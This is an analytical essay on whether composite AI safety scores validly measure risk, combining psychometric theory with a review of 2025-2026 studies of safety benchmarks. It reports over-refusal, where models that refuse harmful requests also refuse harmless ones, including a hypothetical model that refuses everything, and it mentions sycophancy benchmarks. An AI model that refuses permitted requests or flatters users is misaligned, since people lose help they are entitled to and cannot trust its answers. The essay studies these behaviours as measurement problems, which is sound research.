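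Readers also have to accept a composite score's definition of the quantity it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two people who disagree about whether aggressiveness includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one of them that a test measures aggressiveness will convince the other that it doesn't. Readers can disagree about "AI risk" in the same way, since some have mass-casualty attacks in mind and others biased hiring software.

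On this account, hand-picked weights are a legitimate first guess, and a record of successful predictions by the weighted score would justify them. Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown.

Samuel Messick (1989) and Michael Kane (1992) treated validity as a property of how a test's scores are interpreted and used, rather than of the test itself. In their view, whoever proposes an interpretation or use has to support it with an argument. This became the dominant position in educational and psychological testing.

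A buyer who uses SaferAI's framework ratings to choose an AI supplier assumes that the rating captures what the company's policy commits it to, that the company keeps its commitments, and that keeping them prevents harm. SaferAI's published reasoning supports only the first assumption. Which weights make sense also depends on how the rating is used. Equal weights might suit a regulator looking for gaps in policies, while an insurer would need weights that reflect expected losses.

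*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because heat makes mercury expand. The paper therefore argues that researchers should study how the attribute produces the score, rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes.

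The two approaches can disagree about the same data. Suppose large AI companies get better safety grades mainly because they can afford more people to write policies and run tests. Size would then produce many of the correlations that a network for safety predicts, such as those between a company's grade and how much safety research it does or how many evaluations it publishes. Cronbach and Meehl would look for further predictions that differ depending on whether the grade reflects size or safety. For Borsboom and colleagues, the grade doesn't measure safety, however many of the predicted correlations hold, because differences in safety don't cause the differences in grades.

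On the causal account, no choice of weights can make the composite a valid measure of AI risk unless AI risk is a single attribute that varies between companies and affects their grades. If it is, the right weights depend on how strongly it affects each indicator, which is an empirical question.

### Reflective and formative indicators

The causal account fits reflective indicators, which are effects of the latent quantity. For example, the latent quantity might be a language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Testers might write 100 harmful requests on different topics, and a model with a strong tendency to refuse will turn down most of them. Results on different requests should therefore correlate across models. Dropping 20 requests at random would make the estimate less precise, but it would still estimate the same tendency.

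Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses mathematics benchmarks to explain which correlations to expect. If two benchmarks both reflect mathematical ability, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other (convergent validity). The two should also correlate more closely with each other than with a history quiz (discriminant validity), because otherwise they might only reflect a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

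Formative indicators make up the quantity or help to produce it. The risk score for systems A and B is formative because dangerous capability, weak safeguards and exposure each add to the risk, and no common cause has to move all three in the same direction. A low or even negative correlation between formative indicators is therefore not a defect. But leaving one out changes what the score means. Without exposure, system A's score would describe the system but no longer reflect how widely people use it.

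Measuring each component may not be enough, however. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) draws on safety engineering, which treats safety as a result of how technical, human and organisational parts interact, so harm can occur even when every part works as intended. The paper reviews 791 measures of how well AI systems meet ethical principles. Of these, 57% assess the model and 43% its output, with some overlap, while only 25% assess how users interact with the output. A weighted sum of separate components has no term for interactions, so it would miss harm that arises from them even if it included every component.

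You can't tell from a score's name whether its indicators are reflective or formative. In the AI Safety Index, a company's safety culture might lead it to test its models, protect whistleblowers and publish its policies. The company's domain grades would then be reflective indicators of that culture. Or responsible development might consist of doing these things, which would make the grades formative indicators. The difference matters when a company adopts a whistleblower policy only to improve its grade. The company has become more responsible if the indicators are formative, but if they are reflective, its culture hasn't changed and the grade has become misleading. Cronbach and Meehl cite a similar distinction for coaching. If coaching improves both pupils' test scores and their schoolwork, the test can still be valid, but if it improves only the test scores, the test is a poor measure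 of ability.

Some indicators are neither reflective nor formative. Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) list several other legitimate relations, including one in which the observed variables affect each other directly. A publicised incident might lead a company to test its models more, and the extra tests might give it more results to publish. Incidents, testing and publication would then correlate without a hidden attribute causing them.

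### The dispute over formative measurement

Researchers used to expect all valid indicators of a construct to correlate. Kenneth Bollen and Richard Lennox argued in 1991 that this rule, like several others in common use, depends on the measurement model. Losing a job and losing a relative both cause stress, for example, but people who lose their jobs aren't especially likely to lose a relative as well. A researcher who insisted on high correlations would throw out real causes of stress. The formative model for such cases is

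$$\eta = \gamma_1x_1 + \gamma_2x_2 + \dots + \gamma_Kx_K + \zeta$$

where η is the latent quantity, each γ is the effect of one indicator on it, and ζ, the disturbance, stands for all the causes that the researcher left out. A composite score has the same form without the ζ.

It matters whether the model includes an error term, ζ. *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) distinguishes causal indicators, which affect a latent quantity but leave some of its variation to ζ, from composite indicators, which add up to a total with no ζ. *Evaluating Effect, Composite, and Causal Indicators in Structural Equation Models* (Bollen, 2011) argues that validity is mostly a question for causal indicators. It makes sense to ask whether unemployment is a valid indicator of stress, but much less sense to ask whether an exam mark is a valid indicator of a total that includes it by definition.

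Edwards (2011), in *The fallacy of formative measurement*, rejects the whole approach, arguing that it relies on ideas about constructs, measures and causality that are difficult to defend. The refusal rate in the A and B example illustrates the problem, because editing the 80% figure in a table of results wouldn't make anybody safer. Weak safeguards raise the risk and also lower the refusal rate, so the refusal rate is a reflective indicator of the safeguards. The claim that weak safeguards increase risk needs its own evidence. *Reconsidering Formative Measurement* (2007) is less sweeping but also advises researchers to choose reflective measures whenever possible.

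Formative models are also difficult to estimate in practice, because the indicator data alone are compatible with any values of the γ's. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, notes that data may be unable to determine such a model unless it also includes observed consequences of the latent quantity. The consequences of AI risk are harms, and there is no adequate record of them.

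Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017) argue in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* that some indicators directly affect their latent variable, though they call their view a "minority report" in the subtitle. Kruasom handles the disagreement by asking the builders of a score whether the quantity exists apart from the indicators they chose. If it does, they need a disturbance term and evidence about the effects. If they only have a weighted list, they should call it a composite or an index.

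That seems to be the right question for AI risk. The chance that a system will cause serious harm exists whether or not anybody builds an index, so a causal-formative model of it is possible in principle. But authors who choose the weights γ by judgement and set the disturbance term ζ to zero are assuming all the values that such a model would have to estimate. Neither side of the dispute offers a reason to treat the resulting total as an estimate of the latent quantity.

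Schuberth, Henseler and Dijkstra (2018), in *Confirmatory Composite Analysis*, treat a composite as an artefact that people design for a purpose, and ask whether it is useful rather than whether it corresponds to something in nature. Answering this requires at least one variable outside the composite, because usefulness can only be judged against the composite's purpose. Their method lets builders fix the weights in advance, and it can still show that a composite is wrong.

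The test assumes that the composite carries all the information its indicators contain about outside variables. If so, regressing any outside variable on the indicators should give coefficients in the same ratio as the weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the coefficients should be in the ratio 5:3:2, whether the outside variable is reported incidents or insurance claims. If incidents depended almost entirely on one indicator, such as exposure, the composite would lose information that its users need.

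A hand-picked weight therefore stands for something different under each model:

| | Reflective model | Causal-formative model | Composite as an artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | The latent quantity causes the indicators | The indicators and other causes produce the latent quantity | The indicators and weights define the score |
| Should the indicators correlate? | Yes, once they point the same way | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
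| Effect of dropping an indicator | Less precision | A missing cause | A different score |
| What a weight should reflect | How closely the indicator follows the quantity | How strongly the indicator affects the quantity | What the score is for |

### What hand-picked weights do to reliability

For reflective indicators it is possible to calculate how much precision a bad set of weights costs. As *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* explains, the reflective model comes from classical test theory, in which an observed score is the sum of a true score and random error. With a single latent quantity, or factor, the model for each indicator is

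$$x_k = \lambda_k\eta + \varepsilon_k$$

Here λ_k is the loading, which is how strongly η affects indicator k, and ε_k is everything else that affects it. Suppose that η and all the indicators have a variance of 1, and that the ε's are unrelated to η and to each other. The loading is then the correlation between the indicator and η, and the variance of ε_k is 1 − λ_k². Substituting the model into the formula for the composite gives

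$$C = \Big(\sum_k w_k\lambda_k\Big)\eta + \sum_k w_k\varepsilon_k$$

Since η and the ε's are unrelated, their variances add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(C) = \Big(\sum_k w_k\lambda_k\Big)^2 + \sum_k w_k^2(1-\lambda_k^2)$$

The composite's reliability as a measure of η is the share of this variance that comes from η:

$$\rho = \frac{\big(\sum_k w_k\lambda_k\big)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(C)}$$

Suppose a score combines three indicators with loadings of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The third might be a reviewer's grade for a company's plans to control highly capable AI, which is hard to judge but gets a weight of 0.5 because it is important. The first two get weights of 0.2 and 0.3, so the indicator with the highest loading counts least. The weighted loadings add up to 0.18 + 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.51, and squaring this gives 0.260. The error variance is 0.04 × 0.19 + 0.09 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.91 = 0.293. The reliability is therefore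 0.260 ÷ (0.260 + 0.293) = 0.47, which means that more than half of the variance in the score does not come from η.

Other weights do better with the same data. The last column of the table gives the share of randomly chosen pairs that the composite would put in the wrong order, assuming normal distributions.

| Weights for loadings 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | Reliability | Correlation with η | Pairs in the wrong order |
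|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 26% |
| Equal | 0.65 | 0.81 | 20% |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 16% |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 14% |
| 0.79, 0.16, 0.05 (best) | 0.83 | 0.91 | 13% |

The best weights are proportional to λ_k/(1 − λ_k²), so they depend on how closely each indicator follows η, not on how important it is. In the example, giving the most weight to the indicators considered most important reduced the score's reliability. The first indicator alone would have been more reliable than either that score or an equally weighted one.

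Using more indicators reduces the loss of reliability from these weights. With thirty indicators, ten at each loading, the same pattern of weights gives a reliability of 0.90, compared with 0.95 for equal weights and 0.98 for the best weights. This agrees with the earlier finding that weights matter little with many positively correlated indicators. However, most AI risk composites have only a few top-level components.

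An unweighted sum is the best estimate of η only if λ_k/(1 − λ_k²) is the same for every indicator, which means that all the loadings are equal. There must also be a single factor and uncorrelated errors. The assumptions are different if the indicators define the construct instead of reflecting it. For example, *Social connection and cognitive health* describes the common practice of summing items about a person's social life into an index of social integration. This practice assumes that the items make up the construct exactly, with equal weights and no measurement error, and those assumptions often fail.

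Scores with a reliability of 0.47 could still change little if testers repeated the tests, because the ε's include lasting peculiarities of an indicator, such as confusing wording in one benchmark, as well as random error. If the ε's consisted only of such peculiarities, a second round of testing would reproduce every score exactly, but only 47% of the variance would come from η. The agreement between repeated tests therefore gives an upper limit on how well they measure the latent quantity.

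Shared peculiarities cause a worse problem, because the factor in a fitted model can reflect them instead of η. For example, in a one-factor model of Pal's four sub-scores, the attack success rate and the uplift would probably have the highest loadings because they overlap almost completely. The "best" weights would then put most of the weight on what is nearly a single measurement.

### Conditions that a score can fail

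The claim that a composite measures a latent quantity implies several other claims that could turn out to be false. Most of these also apply to formative indices, but in a different form.

| Condition | Evidence against it | For a formative index |
|---|---|---|
| A defined construct | Informed users disagree about what falls under it | Applies, and matters more, because the definition decides which indicators belong |
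| A stated measurement model | The authors can't explain what dropping an indicator would change | Applies |
| Aligned directions | A higher value sometimes means less of the quantity | Applies to each indicator's effect on the total; the indicators need not correlate positively |
| Adequate dimensional fit | One factor leaves clear correlations unexplained | Does not apply |
| The same functioning across groups | Systems with equal η get different expected scores | Applies to how testers measure each indicator and to whether the same weights suit every group |
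| Relations to outside variables | Predicted relations fail, or a rival explanation predicts them equally well | Applies, and carries most of the burden |

Dimensional fit is the condition that researchers can test with the indicators alone, but they need at least four. Three indicators have three correlations, which in the worked example are 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The model also has three loadings to adjust, so it reproduces the correlations exactly and can't fail the test. Four indicators have six correlations and four loadings, which leaves two restrictions to test. One is that r₁₂ × r₃₄ must equal r₁₃ × r₂₄, where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second indicators, and so on.

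The number of systems matters as much as the number of indicators. SaferAI's ratings have four top-level dimensions, so the test is possible in principle. But with twelve companies, an observed correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.1 to 0.83, which is compatible with almost any model.

Researchers usually summarise fit with standard indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how far a model improves on one in which no variables correlate, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures the remaining misfit, adjusted for the number of restrictions the model imposes. Kearns cites conventions that treat a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA of at most 0.10 as acceptable. A later section covers how AI benchmarks perform on these tests.

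Good fit can't establish that a latent quantity causes the indicators, because models with different causal claims can fit the same data equally well, as Kruasom notes. Choosing indicators to improve fit can even make a score worse. Cronbach and Meehl warned that high internal consistency may lower validity. For example, fifty versions of one jailbreak would correlate almost perfectly but provide little information about other attacks. Kruasom describes a slower version of this problem, "construct drift", in which researchers keep dropping indicators that correlate poorly with the rest. A risk index might lose its exposure indicators this way, then its governance indicators, and end up measuring only refusals while still being called a risk index.

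As an example of functioning across groups, suppose two models would each refuse 70% of harmful requests on their own. One is available only through an online service, where a separate filter blocks half of the harmful requests the model would have answered. Anyone can download the other. Testers would record refusal rates of 85% and 70%, even though the models have the same tendency to refuse. The 15-point gap is bias if the construct is that tendency. But if the construct is the safety of the product as people use it, the gap is a real difference and the filter belongs in the score.

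A factor can also depend on which models researchers include. Kearns doubts whether language models form a stable "population", since companies may release only those that do well in internal tests and the field changes quickly.

A factor that explains differences between companies may not explain changes within one. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a causal relation in a model of differences between people doesn't apply to any individual person. To draw conclusions about individuals, researchers have to model what happens within each person. Likewise, even if a single factor explained why Anthropic scores higher than Mistral, a rise in Mistral's score next year wouldn't necessarily reflect a rise in that factor.

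Outside variables offer more direct tests. Cronbach and Meehl mention a scale of attitudes towards the church, whose makers checked that churchgoers and others scored differently. Too close a match would also have been suspicious, because attitudes and attendance aren't the same thing. AI researchers can go further than psychologists because they can create the groups they compare. They could retrain a copy of a model so that it no longer refuses anything. If its safety score stayed the same, the score would have failed the test. They could also have a company answer a survey it had ignored, with no change in its practices, and see how far its grade rises. This would test the disclosure explanation far better than another round of grading.

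### Composites as value judgements

Many composites don't need to meet all these conditions, because they don't have to measure a latent quantity. When a university counts an exam for 60% of a course mark and an essay for 40%, it is deciding what to reward. Students can argue that the weights are unfair, but not that they are inaccurate, because there are no true weights to estimate. Similarly, a regulator with ten inspectors and a hundred AI systems needs a rule for which systems to inspect first, and a weighted score is a reasonable way to specify it.

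A rule like this needs justified trade-offs. A regulator who adopted the weights in the A and B example would have to defend counting one extra hazardous task as much as 125,000 extra users. The regulator would also have to explain whether strong safeguards may fully offset high capability, and who had the authority to decide. If the score triggers an inspection, the threshold also needs a justification. Rismani and colleagues found that many existing measures come with little guidance on thresholds.

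The inputs still have to be accurate. Kruasom notes that a composite can be calculated exactly from components that contain measurement error. A regulator may decide that refusals count for 30%, but the refusal rate itself has to be measured.

The regulator should not describe the result as a measurement of risk, because the likelihood and severity of harm don't depend on anyone's priorities. If the regulator swapped the weights for capability and safeguards, system A's score would fall from 56 to 44 and system B's would rise from 50 to 56, but neither system would be more or less dangerous than before. "Inspection priority" would be an accurate name for the score.

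SaferAI's ratings come fairly close to meeting the standard for a value judgement, because their weights are published and their benchmark is openly aspirational. The AI Safety Index falls short because it weights its domains equally without argument. Anyone who reports a composite score as a level of safety or risk is making an empirical claim and needs evidence for it, even if they defend the weights as a value judgement.

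A composite score can also combine measured quantities using weights chosen by judgement. Assessors could use a reflective measurement model to estimate an AI model's tendency to refuse from its responses to many requests, estimate its capability separately, and check both estimates against outside variables. They could then combine the two with openly chosen weights. Keeping the estimates separate from the weights would let critics dispute the estimates with data and the weights with arguments about priorities.

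## Do AI safety scores behave as measures of one quantity?

If a safety score measures one latent quantity, that quantity should account for the correlations among the score's indicators. Benchmark builders seldom check whether it does. For *Measuring what Matters: Construct Validity in Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 expert reviewers examined 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences and found weaknesses in how researchers defined what they wanted to measure, chose tasks and scored answers. The paper concludes that very few benchmarks offer rigorous evaluation. The review covers language-model benchmarks in general, not safety benchmarks in particular.

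Three studies from August to October 2026 examined safety benchmarks directly. Their results mostly indicate that safety scores do not behave as measures of one quantity, but some of the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

### How item response theory works

Item response theory estimates a test-taker's ability from the particular questions it passes and fails, not just from how many it passes. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, treat language models as the test-takers, prompts as the items and safe replies as correct answers. They use the two-parameter model:

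$$P(\text{model } m \text{ passes item } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}$$

Here θ_m is the model's ability, on a scale where 0 is roughly average and 1 is about one standard deviation above it. The item's difficulty, b_j, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The item's discrimination, a_j, is how steeply that chance rises with ability near b_j.

If an item has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 1, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 pass it with probabilities of 27%, 50% and 73%. If its discrimination is 3, the probabilities are 5%, 50% and 95%, so a single answer is much stronger evidence of whether a model's ability is above or below 1. Unlike a plain pass rate, the estimate of θ accounts for such differences between items and stays on the same scale when two models have answered different items.

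The same formula shows which items are worth asking. An item's information about a model is

$$I_j(\theta) = a_j^2\,P_j(1-P_j)$$

where P_j is the model's chance of passing. Information is highest when that chance is 50%, and almost nothing when the model is nearly certain to pass. An adaptive test exploits this by picking the most informative remaining item after every answer. With about ten items chosen this way, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated scores on three of their benchmarks with 18–34% less error than ten random items gave. The advantage fades quickly, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. They also point out that a short test that reproduces a benchmark's score is no evidence that the benchmark predicts safety in use.

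Exams usually have thousands of test-takers, but safety benchmarks have thousands of items and at most a couple of hundred models, which makes the estimates fragile. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half, picked the 25 most discriminating AdvBench items in one half, and refitted them in the other. The items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Adding assumptions that pull extreme values towards typical ones raised this to 68%.

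### Eight benchmarks and three factors

The study collected replies from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks, which together had 5,067 usable items. Five benchmarks (AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and AHB) test whether a model refuses harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful, and Health-ORSC covers requests whose harm depends on context. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

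The researchers estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark. They then used factor analysis on the 134 models with complete scores to find how many latent quantities are needed to reproduce the correlations between the eight abilities.

A one-factor model explains 47% of the variance, and its RMSEA, which measures remaining misfit, is 0.32, above the limit of 0.10 that Kearns cites. Two factors explain 69%, with a CFI of 0.88. Three explain 77%, with a CFI of 0.97, which passes the stricter threshold of 0.95 that this study uses. The RMSEA doesn't reach the level for close fit with any number of factors. Some of the improvement is automatic, because adding factors leaves fewer restrictions to test. Eight benchmarks have 28 correlations, and a one-factor model of them leaves 20 restrictions, while a three-factor model leaves 7.

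There is strong evidence against a single factor, but not for exactly three. One version of the standard test for the number of factors retains three and another retains two. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted a statistical model directly to the individual items, BIC, which penalises extra parameters, favoured two dimensions. Predictions for AI models left out of the fitting kept improving up to four dimensions, though by less each time. They say they can't cleanly decide between two and three.

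They call the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, and describe these names as summaries, not necessarily validated constructs. This caution is justified because two tests of refusing harmful requests fall outside refusal strictness. Do-Not-Answer falls under truthfulness with TruthfulQA, and AdvBench falls under contextual harm with Health-ORSC.

This grouping may instead reflect how the benchmarks are scored. The four benchmarks in the strictness factor all use a language model as the judge. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two that use string matching, which looks for set phrases in a reply. Do-Not-Answer and TruthfulQA use a classifier and a text-similarity measure, respectively. The factors therefore match the type of scoring exactly.

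The choice of scoring method can change results a great deal. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) compared a phrase-based refusal detector with a language-model judge on 11,622 replies. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.35, where 1 is perfect. If the paper had relied on the phrase-based scores, four of its five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or exaggerated. Rescoring all eight benchmarks with one judge would show how much of the three-factor structure comes from the models' behaviour.

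### Benchmarks that pull in opposite directions

The most important result is that models which refuse harmful requests more often also tend to refuse harmless ones more often. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate with each other at 0.89, but with OR-Bench-Hard at −0.67 and −0.77. Differences in scoring method don't easily explain the negative correlations, because all three benchmarks use language-model judges.

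The three benchmark scores therefore partly cancel when averaged. The mean of their pairwise correlations is (0.89 − 0.67 − 0.77) ÷ 3 = −0.18. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that refusing harmless requests raises the score, changes the mean to (0.89 + 0.67 + 0.77) ÷ 3 = 0.78 without changing any replies. The reversed composite is also easier to estimate from a short test. A ranking based on 25 items correlates at 0.96 with the full ranking, compared with 0.79 before the reversal.

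The effective weights show the same conflict. If the three benchmarks had equal weights and equal spreads, OR-Bench-Hard would have an effective weight of −23% in the original average. A higher score on it raises a model's average, but models that do well on it tend to have lower averages because they lose more on the other two benchmarks than they gain on this one.

It would be a mistake to conclude that assessors should use the reversed version. Three imaginary models show what each average rewards:

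| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Average | Average with OR-Bench-Hard reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 67 | 100 |
| Answers everything | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 | 0 |
| Refuses only harmful requests | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67 |

The reversed average behaves more like a measure of one quantity, but that quantity is strictness, and the model that refuses everything ranks first. The original average ranks the most useful model first, but it also gives a model that refuses everything twice the score of one that answers everything, because the set has two tests of harmful requests and only one of harmless requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting distinct abilities separately and justifying the weights of any combined score.

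### Inside a single benchmark

Estimating one ability per benchmark assumes that each benchmark measures one thing. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, using HELM Safety, the Stanford suite whose results the Future of Life Institute's reviewers saw. HELM Safety averages five benchmarks into one score. Four of them could plausibly measure what the paper calls harmful refusal, a model's tendency to decline dangerous requests.

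Three of those four are saturated, meaning almost every model passes almost every item. AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful part of XSTest have average pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94. They could still separate weaker models, but in this pool they add nearly the same amount to every model's score. HarmBench, with a pass rate of 0.67, is the only one of the four with enough variation to analyse, so it probably accounts for much more of the ranking than its one-fifth weight suggests.

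The audit used published results for 81 models on 398 HarmBench items. Two language models had graded each reply on a five-point scale, and the auditors counted a pass only when both gave full marks. Of the items, 199 are direct requests, 99 are requests set in a longer context, and 100 are requests to reproduce copyrighted text.

Stewart and colleagues fitted several models to 80% of the responses and used them to predict the other 20%, repeating this with five random splits. They measured accuracy by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Lower is better. A log-loss of 0.258 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.258), or 77%. Predicting from the overall pass rate alone would give a typical probability of 53%.

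| Model of the responses | Dimensions | Held-out log-loss | Typical probability of the actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-parameter | 1 | 0.470 | 63% |
| One-parameter (equal discriminations) | 1 | 0.330 | 72% |
| Three-parameter (adds a minimum chance of passing) | 1 | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two-parameter, dimensions left free | 2 | 0.287 | 75% |
| Two-parameter, one dimension per item type | 3 | 0.258 | 77% |
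| Two-parameter, one dimension per subject area | 7 | 0.255 | 77% |

The drop from 0.470 to 0.258 exaggerates the case against a single dimension. The two-parameter model includes the one-parameter model as a special case, so it should fit the training responses at least as well. The audit's fit statistics imply that it fits them far worse, which suggests that the fitting procedure failed to find good parameter values. A fairer comparison is between 0.322, the best result for one dimension, and 0.258. This difference is smaller, but the three-dimensional model did better in all five splits.

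Copyright requests account for much of what remains. Stewart and colleagues note that whether a model reproduces a protected text depends heavily on what it memorised in training, and not only on its tendency to refuse. They repeated the comparison without the copyright items and got 0.293 for one dimension and 0.278 for two, which correspond to typical probabilities of 75% and 76%. The second dimension still helped in every split, but the gain was only about one percentage point, so for many purposes the score is close enough to one quantity.

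HarmBench's three dimensions can rank models differently. Scores for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, so if abilities are normally distributed, the two scores would rank about 21% of pairs of models in opposite orders. Scores for direct and copyright requests correlate at 0.451, which raises that share to about 35%. The score for direct requests is a better guide than the HarmBench average to whether a model helps with direct requests for weapons information.

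The audit therefore weakens the earlier factor analysis only slightly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 HarmBench items, so they apparently left out the copyright requests. Treating the remaining items as measures of a single ability is a reasonable approximation.

### Equal ability, different developers

If HarmBench measures only refusal of harmful requests, two models with the same refusal ability should have the same chance of passing any given item, whoever built them. An item shows differential item functioning if that chance differs by developer. Testing for this can't show which developer's models are safer overall, because it compares only models of similar ability.

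Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three ability bands and calculated, for each item, a combined odds ratio:

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_s A_sD_s/N_s}{\sum_s B_sC_s/N_s}$$

In band s, A and B are the numbers of OpenAI models that pass and fail the item, C and D are the corresponding numbers for Anthropic, and N is the total. Suppose that in one band eight OpenAI models pass and two fail, while two Anthropic models pass and two fail. The odds of passing are 4 to 1 for OpenAI and 1 to 1 for Anthropic, so the odds ratio is 4. A ratio of 1 would mean that the odds were the same for both developers.

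With 398 items and so few models, some large ratios will occur by chance. The auditors simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference and recorded the most extreme item in each. They flagged an item in the real results only if it was more extreme than 95% of those maximums.

Thirteen items passed this threshold when the auditors matched models on a single overall ability, but only one passed when they matched models separately on direct, contextual and copyright requests. With a second method, which treats ability as continuous, the number fell from 17 to 2. This is probably because the developers' models have different strengths across the three types of request, so models matched on an overall score are still unequal on each type.

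There are other possible explanations. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that the separate abilities can absorb real differences between developers, because they are estimated from the same items being tested. Poor matching might also have inflated the original 13 flags if the overall abilities came from the poorly fitting two-parameter model. And models from one company share training methods, so 21 OpenAI models provide much less information than 21 unrelated ones.

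Closed models had an average pass rate of 0.776, compared with 0.507 for openly downloadable ones, but no item showed a large enough difference between equally able models from the two groups to be flagged.

### Would other benchmarks give the same ranking?

Generalizability theory extends the idea of reliability to several sources of error at once. Researchers can use it to estimate how much a ranking would change with different tasks, judges or test conditions, as well as whether a repeated test gives the same score.

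Gringras applied it to 60,112 scored replies from six models on four benchmarks, which covered social bias, truthfulness, correct refusal and sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them). Each model answered the items directly and through three scaffolds, which are programs that organise a model's work. One let the model reason in steps with simple tools, another had a critic review its answer, and the third, map-reduce, split the question into parts for separate calls to the model.

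Differences between models accounted for 1.5% of the variation in individual results. The interaction between model and benchmark, meaning how far models' relative positions change from one benchmark to another, accounted for 1.9%. Differences in difficulty between benchmarks accounted for 15.1%, and most of the rest was variation between individual replies.

The usual generalizability coefficient for a design like this is

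$$G = \frac{\sigma^2_p}{\sigma^2_p + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pI}}{n_I} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pJ}}{n_J} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{pIJ}}{n_In_J}}$$

The numerator, σ²_p, is the variance between models in their true average scores over all the scaffolds and benchmarks that might have been chosen. The other terms measure how much models' relative positions depend on the n_I scaffolds, the n_J benchmarks, and particular combinations of the two. These terms are divided by the number of scaffolds and benchmarks because such errors average out.

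Gringras found G = 0.251, so only about a quarter of the variance in models' averages reflects stable differences between them. He estimates the variance from these differences (σ²_p) at 0.00069, a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. For G to equal 0.251, the error variance must total about 0.0021, a standard deviation of 4.5 points. The choice of tests and scaffolds therefore affects a model's average more than real differences between models do.

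The 95% interval for G is wide, from 0 to 0.879, mainly because the calculation uses only five models. It omits Gemini 3 Pro because an older version of Gemini had answered its sycophancy questions. Four of the five models had overall safety rates between 66.8% and 70.5%, while Claude Opus 4.6 had a rate of 80.5%. Gringras estimated the interval by repeatedly drawing five models at random from these five, with replacement. About a third of such draws leave out Opus, and the remaining models hardly differ. Much of the evidence for stable differences therefore comes from Opus, which Gringras had also used to build most of his test software.

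Other reasonable analysis choices gave different estimates. G was 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that could include Gemini's partial results, and 0.00 on the data before exclusions. All three intervals include zero. Gringras concludes that a single composite is not a defensible basis for deciding whether to release a model. That conclusion follows from the uncertainty, but the data don't show that the reliability is low, because they are nearly as compatible with a very reliable score as with a useless one.

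He also projected that 8 scaffolds and 12 benchmarks would raise G to 0.51. If almost all the error comes from the choice of benchmarks, tripling their number from 4 to 12 cuts the error variance from 0.0021 to 0.0007. That is about equal to σ²_p, so G rises to about 0.5. On the same assumption, raising G to 0.70 would take about 28 benchmarks. Both projections use the same uncertain estimates and assume that the extra benchmarks resemble the first four.

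Averages over scaffolds hide large changes for individual models. On the same sycophancy items, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 percentage points and raised that of Meta's Llama 4 by 18.8. The ranking of models also changed with the answer format. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic on multiple-choice questions, and Opus was the least sycophantic when models answered in their own words. The two formats were scored differently, which may partly explain this change.

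### Related models and unnamed factors

The factor analysis used 134 models, the HELM Safety audit used 81, and Gringras tested six but used only five to calculate the generalizability coefficient. Many of the models in the two larger pools are close relatives. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues began with, 36 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, and several from smaller developers are modified versions of Meta's Llama. Two entries appear to be the same model under different names. Related models tend to pass and fail the same items, so they provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

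The conflict between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones would probably remain after a large correction for non-independence among the models. If the 134 models were worth only 30 independent ones, the weaker of the two negative correlations, −0.67, would have a 95% interval from about −0.83 to −0.41. Finer details, such as whether there is a third factor, might well change.

The results also depend on which models are in the pool. For example, the negative correlation would be weaker if a developer trained its models to answer more harmless requests without becoming less strict about harmful ones.

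Even a clear single factor would not have settled what the scores measure. Kearns found that the dominant factor in ordinary factor models of capability benchmarks appears to be a proxy for the size of the AI model. Larger models do better on almost everything, so their scores rise together whether or not the benchmarks share a more specific ability. He proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence scores, which are measured with error. On results from a public leaderboard, it fitted better than the ordinary factor model after adjusting for the number of parameters in each statistical model, and it removed the dominant factor.

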